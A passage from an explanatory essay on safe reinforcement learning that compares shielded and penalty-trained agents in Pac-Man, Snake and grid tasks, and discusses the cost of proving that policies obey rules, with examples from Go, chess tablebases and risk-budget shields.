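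Jansen and colleagues report much larger differences in Pac-Man. The player gains 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 point per step and 500 for being caught. They first observed how ghosts move in small mazes, and used the resulting probabilities to calculate risks ten steps ahead. Their shield also became more permissive whenever the agent stopped making progress. These are the averages over 300 games of training:

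| Maze | Score, no shield | Score, shield | Win rate, no shield | Win rate, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, 1 ghost | −359.6 | 535.3 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6, 2 ghosts | −195.6 | 253.9 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10, 3 ghosts | −220.8 | −40.5 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25, 4 ghosts | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0% | 0% |

In the largest maze, the shield raised the score by 469 points but produced no wins. Ten steps of look-ahead often saved Pac-Man from the nearest ghost, but could not stop several ghosts from surrounding him later.

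The gains in the table are so large partly because the agent was weak. It received three facts about each position: the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision was imminent, and whether a ghost was one step away. It also did no planning without the shield, which planned ten steps ahead.

In two-player Snake, each player steers a snake towards apples of its own colour and tries not to crash. Könighofer and colleagues played 100 games with each of two trained agents. The shielded agent won 96 and the unshielded agent won 54, a gap far too large to be due to chance. This result also calls for caution, because the only feature the agents used was the distance to the next apple, so the unshielded agent had no way to react to the other snake.

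In Pac-Man and Snake, the collisions that the rule forbids also lower the score, so a shield mostly blocks moves that a stronger agent would avoid anyway. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about rules against actions that the score rewards, such as Neufeld's ban on eating ghosts.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares shielded and unshielded agents on *MiniGrid*, a set of small grid puzzles, with five training runs per setting. On a grid with lava, the shielded agents earned high rewards early. The unshielded agent eventually reached a reasonable reward, but slipped into the lava throughout training. With a pursuer on the grid, the unshielded agent never learned to escape and its reward stayed low.

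*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience instead of by playing. Shielded agents did better than unshielded ones when data was scarce, and the two reached similar rewards when there was plenty.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) compares shields by how safe they make the agent and what share of actions they still allow, but doesn't measure reward. Like the number of overrides, the share of allowed actions is a poor guide to performance.

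### Faster learning and a lower optimum

A new agent learns little from games that end almost at once. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Obstacle, a maze of hidden traps. An agent that moves at random, as most do at first, crashes after about 12 steps on average, so it mostly experiences failure. With a shield, it cannot crash and reaches the exit after about 47 steps, so it receives the reward for success often enough to learn from it.

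An agent that learns from failure can also become too cautious. In another of their tasks, Avoid, the agent must cross a grid patrolled by robots. It gains 1,000 points for reaching the far corner and loses 1,000 if a robot catches it. The unshielded agent learned to stay in its own corner, where the robots could not reach it, and averaged −100 points when the best possible average was 991.

Both tasks hide part of the situation from the agent. When Carr and colleagues let the agent see everything, the same learning algorithm quickly found the best policy in all six of their tasks, even without a shield. So the benefit of a shield depends on how hard the task is for the learner.

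A shield, like any other rule, cannot raise the highest achievable score. An agent may learn faster with a shield but still end up with a lower score than it would eventually reach without one. This depends on whether the best policy takes risks that the shield forbids.

Carr and colleagues found a case in which a shield can lower performance. In their Refuel task, a rover earns 10 points for crossing a 6 × 6 grid on limited fuel, and it can recharge at stations along the way. The distance it covers per move is partly random, and it cannot be sure of reaching the goal before the fuel runs out. The shield prevents the rover from running out by making it turn back to recharge just before it would be too far from a station. An unshielded agent risks running out and, in many but not all attempts, arrives in under 13 steps. When episodes were very short, the unshielded agent did better because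 the shielded one never arrived in time.

This disadvantage faded as episodes became longer, because the shielded rover could return to the station and try again when an attempt went badly. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, for example, the rover has an 83% chance of finishing within five attempts and a 97% chance within ten. An unshielded rover that risks everything on a single attempt with a 70% chance of success would do better than the shielded rover when there is time for only one attempt, but worse when there is time for five.

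Könighofer and colleagues trained Snake agents behind either a strict shield, which allowed a risk of at most 1%, or a loose one, which allowed up to 50%. The agents with the strict shield earned slightly less reward during training. The shield kept them away from apples whenever there was a small chance of a collision, which gave the opponent time to finish its own apples first.

In *Safety Through Permissibility*, Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) propose a shield that speeds up learning by also blocking safe actions that cannot lead to the best result. If the designer identifies those actions correctly, the agent avoids exploring them without losing performance. The method assumes that every unsafe action receives the lowest possible reward and ends the episode, and that the game contains no chance. Under those assumptions the best policy never takes an unsafe action, so the conflict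 in Refuel cannot arise.

### What happens when the shield comes off

An agent that never experiences the consequences of a bad move may never learn to avoid it. Könighofer and colleagues tested this with a more capable Snake agent, a neural network that received the map and the positions of both snakes and the apples. They rewarded it for winning by cutting off the other snake, which encouraged it to take risks. After training, each version played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a shield that allowed at most a 1% risk.

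| Shield in training | Wins, no shield | Average reward, no shield | Wins, shield | Average reward, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 870 | 78.1 | 913 | 96.0 |
| strict (λ = 0.01), no feedback | 698 | 39.1 | 906 | 93.3 |
| strict (λ = 0.01), penalty for blocked moves | 776 | 60.3 | 919 | 97.5 |
| loose (λ = 0.5), penalty for blocked moves | 741 | 45.1 | 925 | 96.9 |

The agent that trained behind a shield without feedback won 906 games with the shield and 698 without it. Its training had given it no reason to rate the blocked moves as bad, and nothing stopped it from playing them once the shield was gone. Removing the shield reduced wins far less for the agent that had trained without one, because that agent had experienced collisions in training and learned from them.

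A penalty of 100 points for each blocked move helped only partly. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties came too early. The agent was penalized for moves that might lead to a crash some steps later, and it may not have learned to connect those moves with the danger well.

With the shield in place, each of the four agents won between 906 and 925 of 1,000 games, and differences that small could easily be chance. Adding the shield to the agent that had trained without one raised its wins from 870 to 913, which is more than chance would explain. The designer had to keep the shield on during play, but doing so caused no measurable loss of strength in this game.

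Carr and colleagues report a more hopeful result for agents trained for 5,000 episodes. Averaged over six tasks, agents without a shield committed 3,153 violations during training and 1,023 afterwards. When the researchers switched the shield off abruptly after the first 1,000 episodes, the counts were 1,867 and 502. When they applied the shield with a probability that shrank gradually to zero, the counts were 27 and 5.

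The difference from Snake is probably that Könighofer and colleagues removed the shield from finished policies that could no longer learn, whereas Carr and colleagues let their agents keep training. Those agents could learn from the occasional violation while the shield still prevented most of them. Even then a few violations remained, but agents that kept the shield had none.

If the shield has to stay on during play, its calculations also take time. Jansen and colleagues did theirs in advance, which took about six hours for the largest Pac-Man maze. Könighofer and colleagues do theirs during the game, while the snake travels to the next crossing. On the map they measured, looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, but the time grows exponentially with the number of steps. A shield that looks further ahead catches more dangers, but in a fast game it may not finish calculating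 in time.

### Errors in the model

How well a shield works depends on how accurate its model of the game is. The shield blocks safe moves if the model includes events that cannot happen, and lets unsafe moves through if the model leaves out events that can happen.

In the water tank example, the shield forbids the agent to open the valve above 93 litres because the model includes inflows of up to 2 litres per second. If the real inflow never exceeded 1 litre per second, opening the valve would be safe at any level up to 96 litres. The shield would still block it at 94, 95 and 96 litres, so the agent could never use the most energy-efficient policy if that policy opens the valve at those levels. If the real inflow could reach 3 litres per second, the tank could overflow when the agent opened the valve at 93 litres, which the shield permits.

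Designers who want a guarantee therefore prefer a model that includes too many transitions. Carr and colleagues prove that a shield against bad states remains valid as long as the model contains every possible transition, even if the probabilities are unknown. However, the shield may be too cautious. Könighofer and colleagues similarly note that the simplified models earlier shields relied on in large environments can make a shield so restrictive that the agent never finds its best policy. More training does not correct this loss, because the agent cannot try a blocked move and discover that it was safe.

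Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, build a shield that learns from the agent's mistakes. It stores each disastrous move in a table, with the position in which the agent made it, and forbids the agent to repeat it there. In a toy environment, their agent made fewer disastrous moves and earned more reward than the same learning algorithm without the table. If the agent always identifies its mistakes correctly, the table never blocks a safe move. This condition is hard to meet because the real mistake may come many moves before the disaster, as when Pac-Man enters a dead end. The table also gives no protection against a mistake that nobody has made yet.

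A neural network trained on past mistakes could recognise new ones that resemble them. But Shperberg and colleagues warn that it may also block harmless moves, including the best one, and may let the agent repeat an old mistake. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead describes a method that learns a model of the game during training and recalculates the shield every 1,000 episodes. Early in training, this shield is based on little data, so it may also block harmless moves and allow harmful ones until the model improves.

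## What can be proved about a rule, and the extra cost of proof

A shield with a cautious model of the game blocks some moves that would have been safe. Similarly, a designer who insists on proof has to reject some policies that obey the rule, because nobody can prove that they do.

Let S be the set of policies that in fact obey the rule, and C the set of policies that the designer can prove obey it. If the proofs are sound, every policy in C is also in S. Let V\* be the best value of any policy, V\*(S) the best value in S, and V\*(C) the best value in C. The total loss then splits into two parts:

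V\* − V\*(C) = [V\* − V\*(S)] + [V\*(S) − V\*(C)]

Suppose the best unrestricted policy is worth 100 points, the best safe policy 92, and the best provably safe policy 80. The cost of safety is the 8 points lost by following the rule, and the extra cost of proof is the further 12 points lost by requiring proof that the policy is safe.

Better proofs can reduce only the loss of 12. The loss of 8 remains however good the proofs are, unless the designer changes the rule. Certifying a single policy worth 92 is enough to eliminate the loss of 12. More certified policies worth 75 would make no difference. A designer who measures only the total loss of 20 may abandon a rule that agents can follow with little loss, because compliance is hard to prove.

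The split holds only if the proofs' assumptions about the game are true. If one is false, C can include unsafe policies, and V\*(C) can be higher than V\*(S). With V\*(C) = 95, the extra cost of proof would be −3, because the agent scores higher by breaking the rule.

### Go groups and chess endgames

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain, and the opponent captures a chain by filling the last empty point next to it. Under most rules, a player may not make a move that leaves their own stones without an empty neighbour, unless the move captures opposing stones. A chain with two separate enclosed points, or "eyes", is therefore safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once.

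In 1976 the computer scientist David Benson published an algorithm that finds groups of stones that live even if their owner never answers an attack. For Black's stones it works as follows:

1. List Black's chains and the regions that they enclose. A region may contain White stones as well as empty points.
2. Mark a region as *vital* to a chain if every empty point in the region touches that chain.
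3. Delete each chain that has fewer than two vital regions left.
4. Delete each region that touches a deleted chain.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes. The opponent can never capture the chains that remain.

Benson also proved the converse, that every group that can survive without replying to the opponent's moves stays on the list. The algorithm still leaves out many groups that any competent player would save, because saving them requires a reply.

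Suppose a single Black chain encloses four empty points in a row and nothing else. If White plays on one of the two middle points, Black plays on the other and has two eyes, so Black is safe and need not move there until White attacks. But Benson's algorithm deletes the chain because it has only one vital region. If Black always passed, White could fill the space and capture the chain.

If a rule requires Black to secure a certificate for this group before playing elsewhere, Black has to spend a move on one of the middle points, and White gets the best move on the rest of the board. If that move is worth 6 points to whoever plays it first, the extra cost of proof is roughly 6 points, while the cost of safety is zero. A program could avoid this loss with a stronger proof, a search that finds a Black reply to every White attack. That search is quick for four points but can become very long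 for a large group with several weaknesses. Benson's algorithm is fast enough for rules that a program must check on every move, such as a restriction on when the Go program KataGo may pass.

In some chess endgames, proof costs nothing. An *endgame tablebase* is a table of every position with a small number of pieces, together with its result under perfect play. Complete tables exist for up to seven pieces, including the kings. A computer builds them backwards:

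1. Mark every checkmate as lost for the player who is to move.
2. Mark a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. Every other position is a draw.

The table shows exactly which moves obey the rule "never turn a won position into a draw or a loss", so C and S are the same. The rule allows a best policy, so the cost of safety is also zero.

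An agent that follows the rule can still fail to win, because it could move its king back and forth between two won positions until the game ended in a draw by repetition. Tablebases therefore also record a distance, such as the number of moves to checkmate, and an agent that always reduces this distance will finish the game. The tables usually leave out castling, and some ignore the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, so their results hold only under those assumptions. Seven-piece tables already cover hundreds of trillions of positions, so nobody can enumerate every position in full chess this way.

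### A shield with a budget of risk

Most games are too large for a table of every position, and many involve chance. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) proves that a shield can guarantee a limit on risk in such games and still allow the best safe policy.

The theorems assume that the game has finitely many states and actions, and that the designer knows the probabilities of every event that matters for safety. In Pac-Man, the designer must know how the ghosts move but need not know where the coins are. The rule limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state to at most p over the whole game, unlike the thresholds that let an agent take a 1% risk on every move.

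The shield gives the agent a budget of risk, which starts at p. Before each move, the agent chooses an action, or a probability for each of several actions, and assigns a new budget to every state that could come next. It must meet two conditions:

- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the states, must not exceed the current budget.
- No state may receive a budget below the lowest risk that the agent could achieve from there.

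The safety guarantee follows from these conditions. An unsafe state must have a budget of 1, because disaster has already happened there. The average budget starts at p and never rises, so the agent's probability of reaching an unsafe state can't exceed p. If it did, the unsafe states alone would push the average above p.

If the shield knows the lowest achievable risks exactly, it also permits the best safe policy. For any policy that meets the limit, setting each state's budget to the policy's risk from that state satisfies both conditions, so the shield allows the policy. The extra cost of proof is therefore zero.

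In practice, a computer only approximates the lowest risks. The usual method starts from zero and works upwards, so it underestimates the risk if it stops early. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues require an estimate that is never too low. An overestimate keeps the agent safe but rules out some safe policies. They prove that the best value under the shield approaches that of the best safe policy as the error in the estimate shrinks to zero, though the theorem does not give a rate.

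They also need at least one policy with a risk strictly below p. Suppose the limit p is 5% and the safest policy has a risk of exactly 5%. If that risk were estimated at 5.1%, the shield would allow no policy, even though a safe one exists.

An invented example shows how the loss depends on the estimate. Pac-Man has a risk budget of 5% and stands at a fork. The long way round is worth 70 points and has no risk, while a shortcut is worth 100. Half the time, the shortcut leads to an open corridor with no further danger, and half the time to a narrow passage where the lowest achievable risk is 6%. The true risk of the shortcut is therefore 3%, so Pac-Man can always take it and stay within the budget.

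If the shield estimates the risk in the passage as b, the shortcut uses b/2 of the budget. When b/2 exceeds 5%, Pac-Man can take the shortcut only some of the time. We assume that leftover budget has no further use.

| Estimated risk in the passage | Chance of taking the shortcut | Value | Extra cost of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (exact) | 100% | 100 | 0 |
| 10% | 100% | 100 | 0 |
| 12% | 83% | 95 | 5 |
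| 20% | 50% | 85 | 15 |
| 40% | 25% | 77.5 | 22.5 |

The estimate can be up to 4 points too high without any loss because the limit leaves some room. Beyond that, the loss grows with the error.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also tested the shield. In their version of Pac-Man, one ghost patrols a 15 × 19 maze, each coin earns a point, and the risk of being caught within 1,000 steps must stay below 1%. Even without the coins, the model had over 100,000 states. The shielded agent stayed within its risk limit during and after training, in this and every other test setting.

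In a game with lava on a 20 × 20 grid, the shortest path was too risky. The shielded agent found a safer path and earned almost the maximum reward of 1, but it took much longer to learn than an unshielded agent. The comparison of best values leaves out this extra training time. Because the shield barely reduced the best reward, this game provides no evidence about rules that make high scores impossible.

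The shielded agents earned more than agents trained with two standard methods for constrained learning, neither of which learned to earn good rewards under the strict limits. When the researchers relaxed the limit to 50%, one of these methods found roughly the best policy in two of the simpler settings, although it learned more slowly. So part of the shield's advantage came from how strict the limits were.

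A designer who cannot guarantee an overestimate has to choose between reward and safety. *ProSh* gives a bound for shields that rely on a learned estimate of future costs, where a cost is a number that the agent collects for unsafe behaviour. Let d be the limit on the expected total cost, Δ the largest error in the estimate, and γ the discount factor for costs. If the agent starts with a budget of d + 2Δ, it can earn at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit, but its true cost may be as high as

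d + 2Δ + Δ/(1 − γ)

With d = 0.05, Δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, this comes to 0.152, about three times the limit. The formula describes a worst case, and the designer can start with a smaller budget to keep the agent safe. But a smaller budget leaves fewer policies to choose from, which reduces the reward the agent can earn.

### Proofs from data

Usually the designer doesn't know the probabilities and has to estimate them by watching the game. Suppose a ghost entered a corridor in 2 out of 100 observations, and the rule allows Pac-Man to use the corridor only if the probability is below 5%. The best estimate is 2%, but the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is about 6.2%, so the designer cannot show that the corridor meets the rule. If the ghost enters 20 times in 1,000 observations, the upper end falls to about 2.9%, and Pac-Man may use the corridor. If the true probability was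 2% in both cases, the corridor always met the rule, and Pac-Man was kept out at first only because the designer had too few observations to prove it.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the budget method to games with unknown probabilities. They replace each unknown probability with a set of values that contains the true one with high confidence. The shield then assumes that an adversary chooses the worst value from each set. They prove that the shield allows exactly the policies that are safe against this adversary. As the data grows, the sets shrink and the shield approaches the one that could be built from the true probabilities. In their experiments, the reward rose with the number of samples. The experiments also showed that shields built from a single best estimate of each probability could violate the limit.

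The confidence level limits the guarantee. If the sets contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence, up to one shield in twenty may be based on a wrong model.

Another method starts with a small safe region and enlarges it. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, look for a region in which the agent can stay for a given number of steps with high probability. Each stage works as follows:

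1. The agent plays inside the current region, with a shield that blocks moves likely to leave it, and records what happens.
2. The program uses these records to propose a new region. It relies on cautious estimates, which are lower where the agent has less experience.
3. The designer collects fresh data from separate games, and the agent does not learn from them.
4. The program checks the proposed region against the fresh data only.
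5. If the region passes and contains the old one, it replaces the old one, together with a new list of safe moves.

The fresh data matters because the program searches through many possible regions and is likely to pick one that looks safe in the original records only by luck. Checking that region against the same records would repeat the error.

Hashimoto and colleagues assume that they are given an initial safe region and that the game's probabilities depend linearly on a known list of features. They acknowledge that real systems may not be linear and call the linear assumption a compromise between realism and what they can compute.

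Their guarantee also applies only to each stage separately. If the designer chooses a confidence level of 95%, the chance of an unsafe region passing the test is at most 5% at each stage. Over ten independent stages, the chance of at least one such error could reach 40%. To keep the total below 5%, the designer could demand 99.5% confidence at each stage, which requires more data or smaller regions.

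The limit on risk also covers a fixed number of steps, and the versions that run during play look only one step ahead. If each step has a 0.1% chance of taking the agent outside the region, the agent has a 63% chance of leaving within 1,000 steps. When it leaves, the procedure stops or restarts the game, which is easy in a simulation but may be impossible elsewhere. The 2025 budget method gives a stronger guarantee because it limits the risk over the whole game.

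### Does more data reliably improve the trade-off?

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, claim to have established "the first scaling law in AI safety". Their system adds a classifier that predicts whether an action is safe. The system measures the classifier's errors on labelled examples, then picks the best action whose estimated chance of breaking the rule is below a limit. If no action qualifies, it falls back on a default, such as braking.

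The labelled examples also influence training, so the classifier could learn to do well on them in particular. The system therefore checks how the classification would change if the classifier's output moved by up to a margin ξ, and uses the least favourable result. The safety theorem holds if ξ is large enough and the examples resemble the situations the agent will meet.

The claimed scaling law concerns the number of examples, N, needed to keep two error rates below α. One is the rate at which the classifier accepts unsafe actions, and the other the rate at which it rejects safe ones. The second kind of error contributes to the extra cost of proof. Kim and colleagues prove that

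N ≤ A · α⁻ⁿ

where A is a constant and n is the number of dimensions of the input. They assume that the safe set is well behaved and that the classifier can approximate any function. To halve the error, the bound allows for 2ⁿ times as much data:

| Dimensions of the input | Data needed to halve the error, according to the bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as much |
| 4 | 16 times |
| 10 | about 1,000 times |
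| 60 | about 10¹⁸ times |

The bound is an upper limit, so the actual requirement may be far lower. But for an agent with dozens of sensor readings, the bound gives no practical assurance that more data will help much.

The researchers also tested the system on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without entering unsafe areas. With ten million labelled examples and some settings of the limit, the collision rate fell below 1 in 10,000, which no other method they tested achieved. They report up to 140 times better safety than earlier methods at similar performance. This is good evidence that the system worked in that simulation.

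This test is weaker evidence for the scaling law. Kim and colleagues set the margin ξ to 100,000 divided by the number of examples, so ten times as much data automatically made the margin ten times smaller and the system less cautious. In theory, the margin has to cover the gaps between examples. If the examples fill a space of n dimensions evenly, ten times as much data shrinks the typical gap by a factor of 10^(1/n), which is only about 4% in 60 dimensions. Real data may vary in far fewer dimensions, but then the guarantee depends on that being true. Kim and colleagues also plotted reward and collisions as a single combined number, so the curve does not show how much of the improvement came from each.

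Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, studied a related task experimentally instead of deriving a bound. They trained safety probes, which are classifiers that detect harmful content from a language model's internal activity, on 20 models with between 32 and a million labels. The probes' error, measured as the chance of ranking a random harmless example above a harmful one, followed simple curves that depended on model size and the number of labels. This is evidence that detection improves predictably, but they did not measure how much useful behaviour a designer would lose by blocking whatever the probe flags.

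### Should designers require proofs?

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that powerful AI systems should come with such proofs. According to a survey, *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024), the proposal combines a formal description of what counts as safe, a model of the world, and a verifier that checks the system against both. In Pac-Man, these would be the rule against touching ghosts, a model of how the ghosts move, and a program that works out which moves keep the rule. According to the survey, Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that all three are technically difficult to build.

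To show by testing, with 95% confidence, that a failure happens in fewer than one game in a million, a designer needs about three million games without a failure. Those games must also resemble the ones the agent will play later, which is doubtful if an opponent is looking for weaknesses. A proof covers every situation in the model, including those nobody thought to test. People cannot predict a strong agent's moves, as the Deep Blue argument shows, but they can check a certificate without predicting them.

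Critics object that a proof applies only to a model of the world. In chess, the model and the world are nearly the same because the rules define the game completely. For a robot, the difference is much larger. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues acknowledge that designers seldom know the probabilities that most shields rely on. The description of safety can also be wrong. In one of their experiments, Kim and colleagues had a separate AI model label a chatbot's answers as harmful or harmless. A guarantee based on those labels limits how often the chatbot gives answers that the model would label harmful, which may differ from how often the chatbot causes harm.

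Defenders of proofs can reply that testing also relies on an assumption, that the future will resemble the tests. The assumptions behind a proof are at least explicit, so people can examine them one by one. The designer can also monitor them during use and switch to a cautious default when one fails. If ghosts move one square per turn in the model but a ghost moves two during play, the program can detect this at once, though perhaps too late to keep Pac-Man from being caught. The designer can also put uncertainty into the model, as in the robust shields of 2026.

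This reply works well when the model's numbers are wrong, but less well when the model leaves out an event. A robust shield allows for a ghost that enters the corridor more often than expected, but it gives no protection against a second ghost that isn't in the model. So I think the critics are right that a proof alone can't guarantee safety in the world. The proof is still useful, but its limits are a reason to test the model too.

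Adding events to the model can also raise the extra cost of proof, just as assuming a faster inflow makes the water-tank shield more cautious. Suppose that allowing for ghosts that move two squares per turn lowers the best provably safe value in the first example from 80 points to 65. If such ghosts never appear, the extra cost of proof rises from 12 points to 27.

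## Training an agent with penalties for breaking rules

An agent that loses points in training for breaking a rule can learn to take the rule into account when it plans. Unlike a shielded agent, it may still break the rule when doing so gains more points than it loses. How well the penalty works depends on how the designer combines it with the game score. Neufeld tested two ways of combining them in Pac-Man, using the rule against eating ghosts.

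### A weighted sum or strict priority

In both methods, the agent learns two estimates for each action a in each state s. Q_x(s, a) is the expected number of points the agent will earn from then on, and Q_N(s, a) is the expected total penalty, at −1 per violation. Without discounting, Q_N = −0.3 means an expected 0.3 violations.

With a *weighted sum*, the agent takes the action with the highest value of

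Q_x(s, a) + w · Q_N(s, a)

The weight w is the price of a violation in points, so it does the same job as a Lagrange multiplier.

With *strict priority*, no number of points can pay for a violation. The agent chooses in two steps:

1. Keep only the actions with the highest value of min(Q_N(s, a), C), where C is a threshold.
2. Among these, take the action with the highest Q_x(s, a).

Neufeld sets the threshold C to zero. Since Q_N is never above zero, the threshold then has no effect, and the agent always prefers the action with fewer expected violations, however small the difference.

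Suppose one corridor is worth 100 points but carries a 1% chance of one violation, and another is worth 20 points and carries no risk. If avoiding violations takes strict priority over points, Pac-Man takes the safe corridor. With a weighted sum that subtracts w points per violation, the risky corridor is worth 100 − 0.01w on average, so he takes the safe one only if w is above 8,000.

If some policy obeys the rule completely and the estimates are exact, strict priority yields the highest-scoring policy that obeys it. A weighted sum does the same if the weight w is high enough. Neufeld takes the weighted-sum result from an earlier theorem by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which guarantees that a suitable weight exists, but the designer still has to find it.

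Neufeld also proves that the size of the penalty has no effect on which policies count as obeying the rule, and concludes that the designer can ignore the size. This is true for strict priority, where only the ranking of actions matters. In a weighted sum, it holds only if the designer adjusts w to compensate for any change in the penalty. With w = 10,000, the risky corridor is worth 0 and Pac-Man avoids it. If the designer halves the penalty and keeps w the same, the corridor is worth 50 and Pac-Man takes it.

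To decide when to apply the penalty, Neufeld uses a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from written rules. The main rule in Pac-Man is a duty to be benevolent. Under further rules, eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person, and eating a person is not benevolent. The program derives from these rules that a particular move is forbidden. This approach lets the designer edit the rules in a readable form. When Neufeld added an explicit permission to eat the ghost and trained the agents again, they behaved exactly like an agent with no rule.

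The same program can also filter moves during play. It checks only whether a move is forbidden now, so it doesn't need a model of how the ghosts move, but it also cannot steer Pac-Man away from a position in which every move will soon be forbidden. When every move is forbidden, it picks the one that breaks the rules least.

### A ban learned from examples

The ghost-eating ban comes from an earlier experiment by Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, reported in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018). They considered an agent that sees examples of acceptable behaviour but never the rules behind it. They used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward that would explain the observed behaviour.

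The demonstrations did not come from people. The researchers trained an agent with a penalty of 1,000 points for eating a ghost, made it move at random 3% of the time to imitate human error, and recorded 100 games. From these, the method inferred how much each event was worth to the demonstrator. The table gives the inferred values after rescaling to the size of the game's own points:

| Event | Points in the game | Value inferred from the demonstrations |
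|---|---|---|
| eating a dot | +10 | about +3 |
| winning | +500 | about +53 |
| eating a ghost | +200 | about −930 |
| losing | −500 | about −225 |

An agent trained on the inferred values ate 0.03 ghosts per game and averaged 1,268.52 points over 100 games, while one trained on the game's own points averaged 1,675.86. The 407-point difference is about the value of two ghosts. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) reports that agents in this experiment ate around two ghosts per game when the rule had little weight.

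Noothigattu and colleagues also calculated upper limits on the score, 2,170 points if the agent eats ghosts and 1,370 if it does not. The agent that avoided ghosts reached 93% of its limit, and the unrestricted agent reached 77%. If both had played perfectly, the ban might have lowered the score by up to 800 points, the value of four ghosts. The measured gap was about half of that, partly because the unrestricted agent was not good enough to eat every available ghost, so the ban would lower a better player's score by more.

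The researchers then added a third component, called an orchestrator, which chose at every step which of the two trained policies would make the next move. Its choice depended on a weight λ, which ranged from 0 (points alone) to 1 (the inferred values alone). The agent ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or lower, and almost none when it was 0.22 or higher.

One would expect such a sudden change when the penalty for eating a ghost is fixed. The immediate reward for eating one is 200(1 − λ) − 930λ, which turns negative when λ exceeds about 0.18. The observed tipping point is slightly higher, presumably because the orchestrator also takes later rewards into account. A designer therefore couldn't use a moderate λ to get an agent that eats only an occasional ghost.

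At moderate values of λ above the tipping point, the agent played for points while no ghost was edible and switched to the ghost-avoiding policy as soon as one became edible. An observer can see which policy is in control at any moment. This gives people some of the predictability they wanted from a rule, although each policy is still hard to interpret.

### Adding the rule before or after training

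Neufeld's first experiment used a maze of 5 × 3 squares with 11 food pellets, one randomly moving ghost and one power pellet, which makes the ghost edible for a while. The scoring was the same as in Noothigattu and colleagues' experiment, including a loss of 1 point for every step. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games.

| Trained on | Filter during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
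|---|---|---|---|---|
| points only | no | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| points only | yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| points and rule | no | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| points and rule | yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The weighted sum and strict priority led to the same policy, so the last two rows describe both. The last agent ate only one ghost in 1,000 games, by accident, when Pac-Man collided with it at the moment he ate the power pellet.

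The second and fourth agents played under the same rule and the same filter, but the fourth scored 423 points more. The only difference is that it had learned about the rule in training, so the ban alone does not explain the 416-point drop between the first two rows.

The published numbers are enough to work out where the points went, assuming that every game ended in a win or a loss:

| Trained on | Filter | From wins and losses | From ghosts | From food, less time | Total |
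|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| points only | no | 185 | 170 | 87 | 442 |
| points only | yes | −34 | 0 | 59 | 25 |
| points and rule | no | 320 | 28 | 85 | 434 |
| points and rule | yes | 363 | 0 | 85 | 448 |

When Neufeld added the filter after training, the agent lost 170 points because it could no longer eat ghosts and another 219 because it won fewer games. Pac-Man can win without eating ghosts, but this agent had learned to chase the ghost. The filter blocks only the final step of the chase, which probably often leaves Pac-Man beside a ghost that is about to become dangerous again.

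Neufeld compares this with a self-driving car that may not enter private land. If the car learns of the ban only at the boundary, it has to turn back, whereas a car that knew in advance would have taken another road. The agent in the earlier example of moves A and B had the same problem. It ignored the rule until the rule blocked a move, and so lost five times as much as necessary.

### An agent that scores more under a rule

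The agent with the rule and the filter averaged 6.5 points more than the unrestricted agent. An unrestricted agent can make any move that a restricted one can, so its lower average suggests that it had not found its best policy.

With 1,000 games each, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 37 points, so the 6.5-point gap could easily be chance. The breakdown of the scores is better evidence that the free agent played badly. It earned 170 points per game from ghosts but lost 178 by winning less often. A good free player would eat the ghost when this was safe and otherwise play like the restricted agent, so it should be able to earn some of the ghost points without losing so many games.

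The results show that the ban steered a mediocre learner away from a habit that was losing it games. They therefore don't show that the ban doesn't reduce performance. To measure any reduction, Neufeld would have needed the best policy without the ban, which could be calculated exactly in such a small maze.

Training on the rule was not enough by itself either. Without the filter, the agent still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. Neufeld recommends using both, so that the agent learns to plan around the rule and the filter catches any remaining violations.

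### The larger maze

The second experiment used a larger maze with two ghosts. It has too many states for the agent to store a separate estimate for each, so Neufeld estimated the values from a few features, such as the number of ghosts within one step of Pac-Man. The agents trained for 300 games and again played 1,000. The last column subtracts 200 points for each ghost eaten:

| Trained on | Filter | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game | Score without ghost points |
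|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| points only | no | 90.8% | 1,545.91 | 1.669 | 1,212 |
| points only | yes | 91.1% | 1,216.41 | 0.043 | 1,208 |
| points and rule | no | 91.9% | 1,228.40 | 0.034 | 1,222 |
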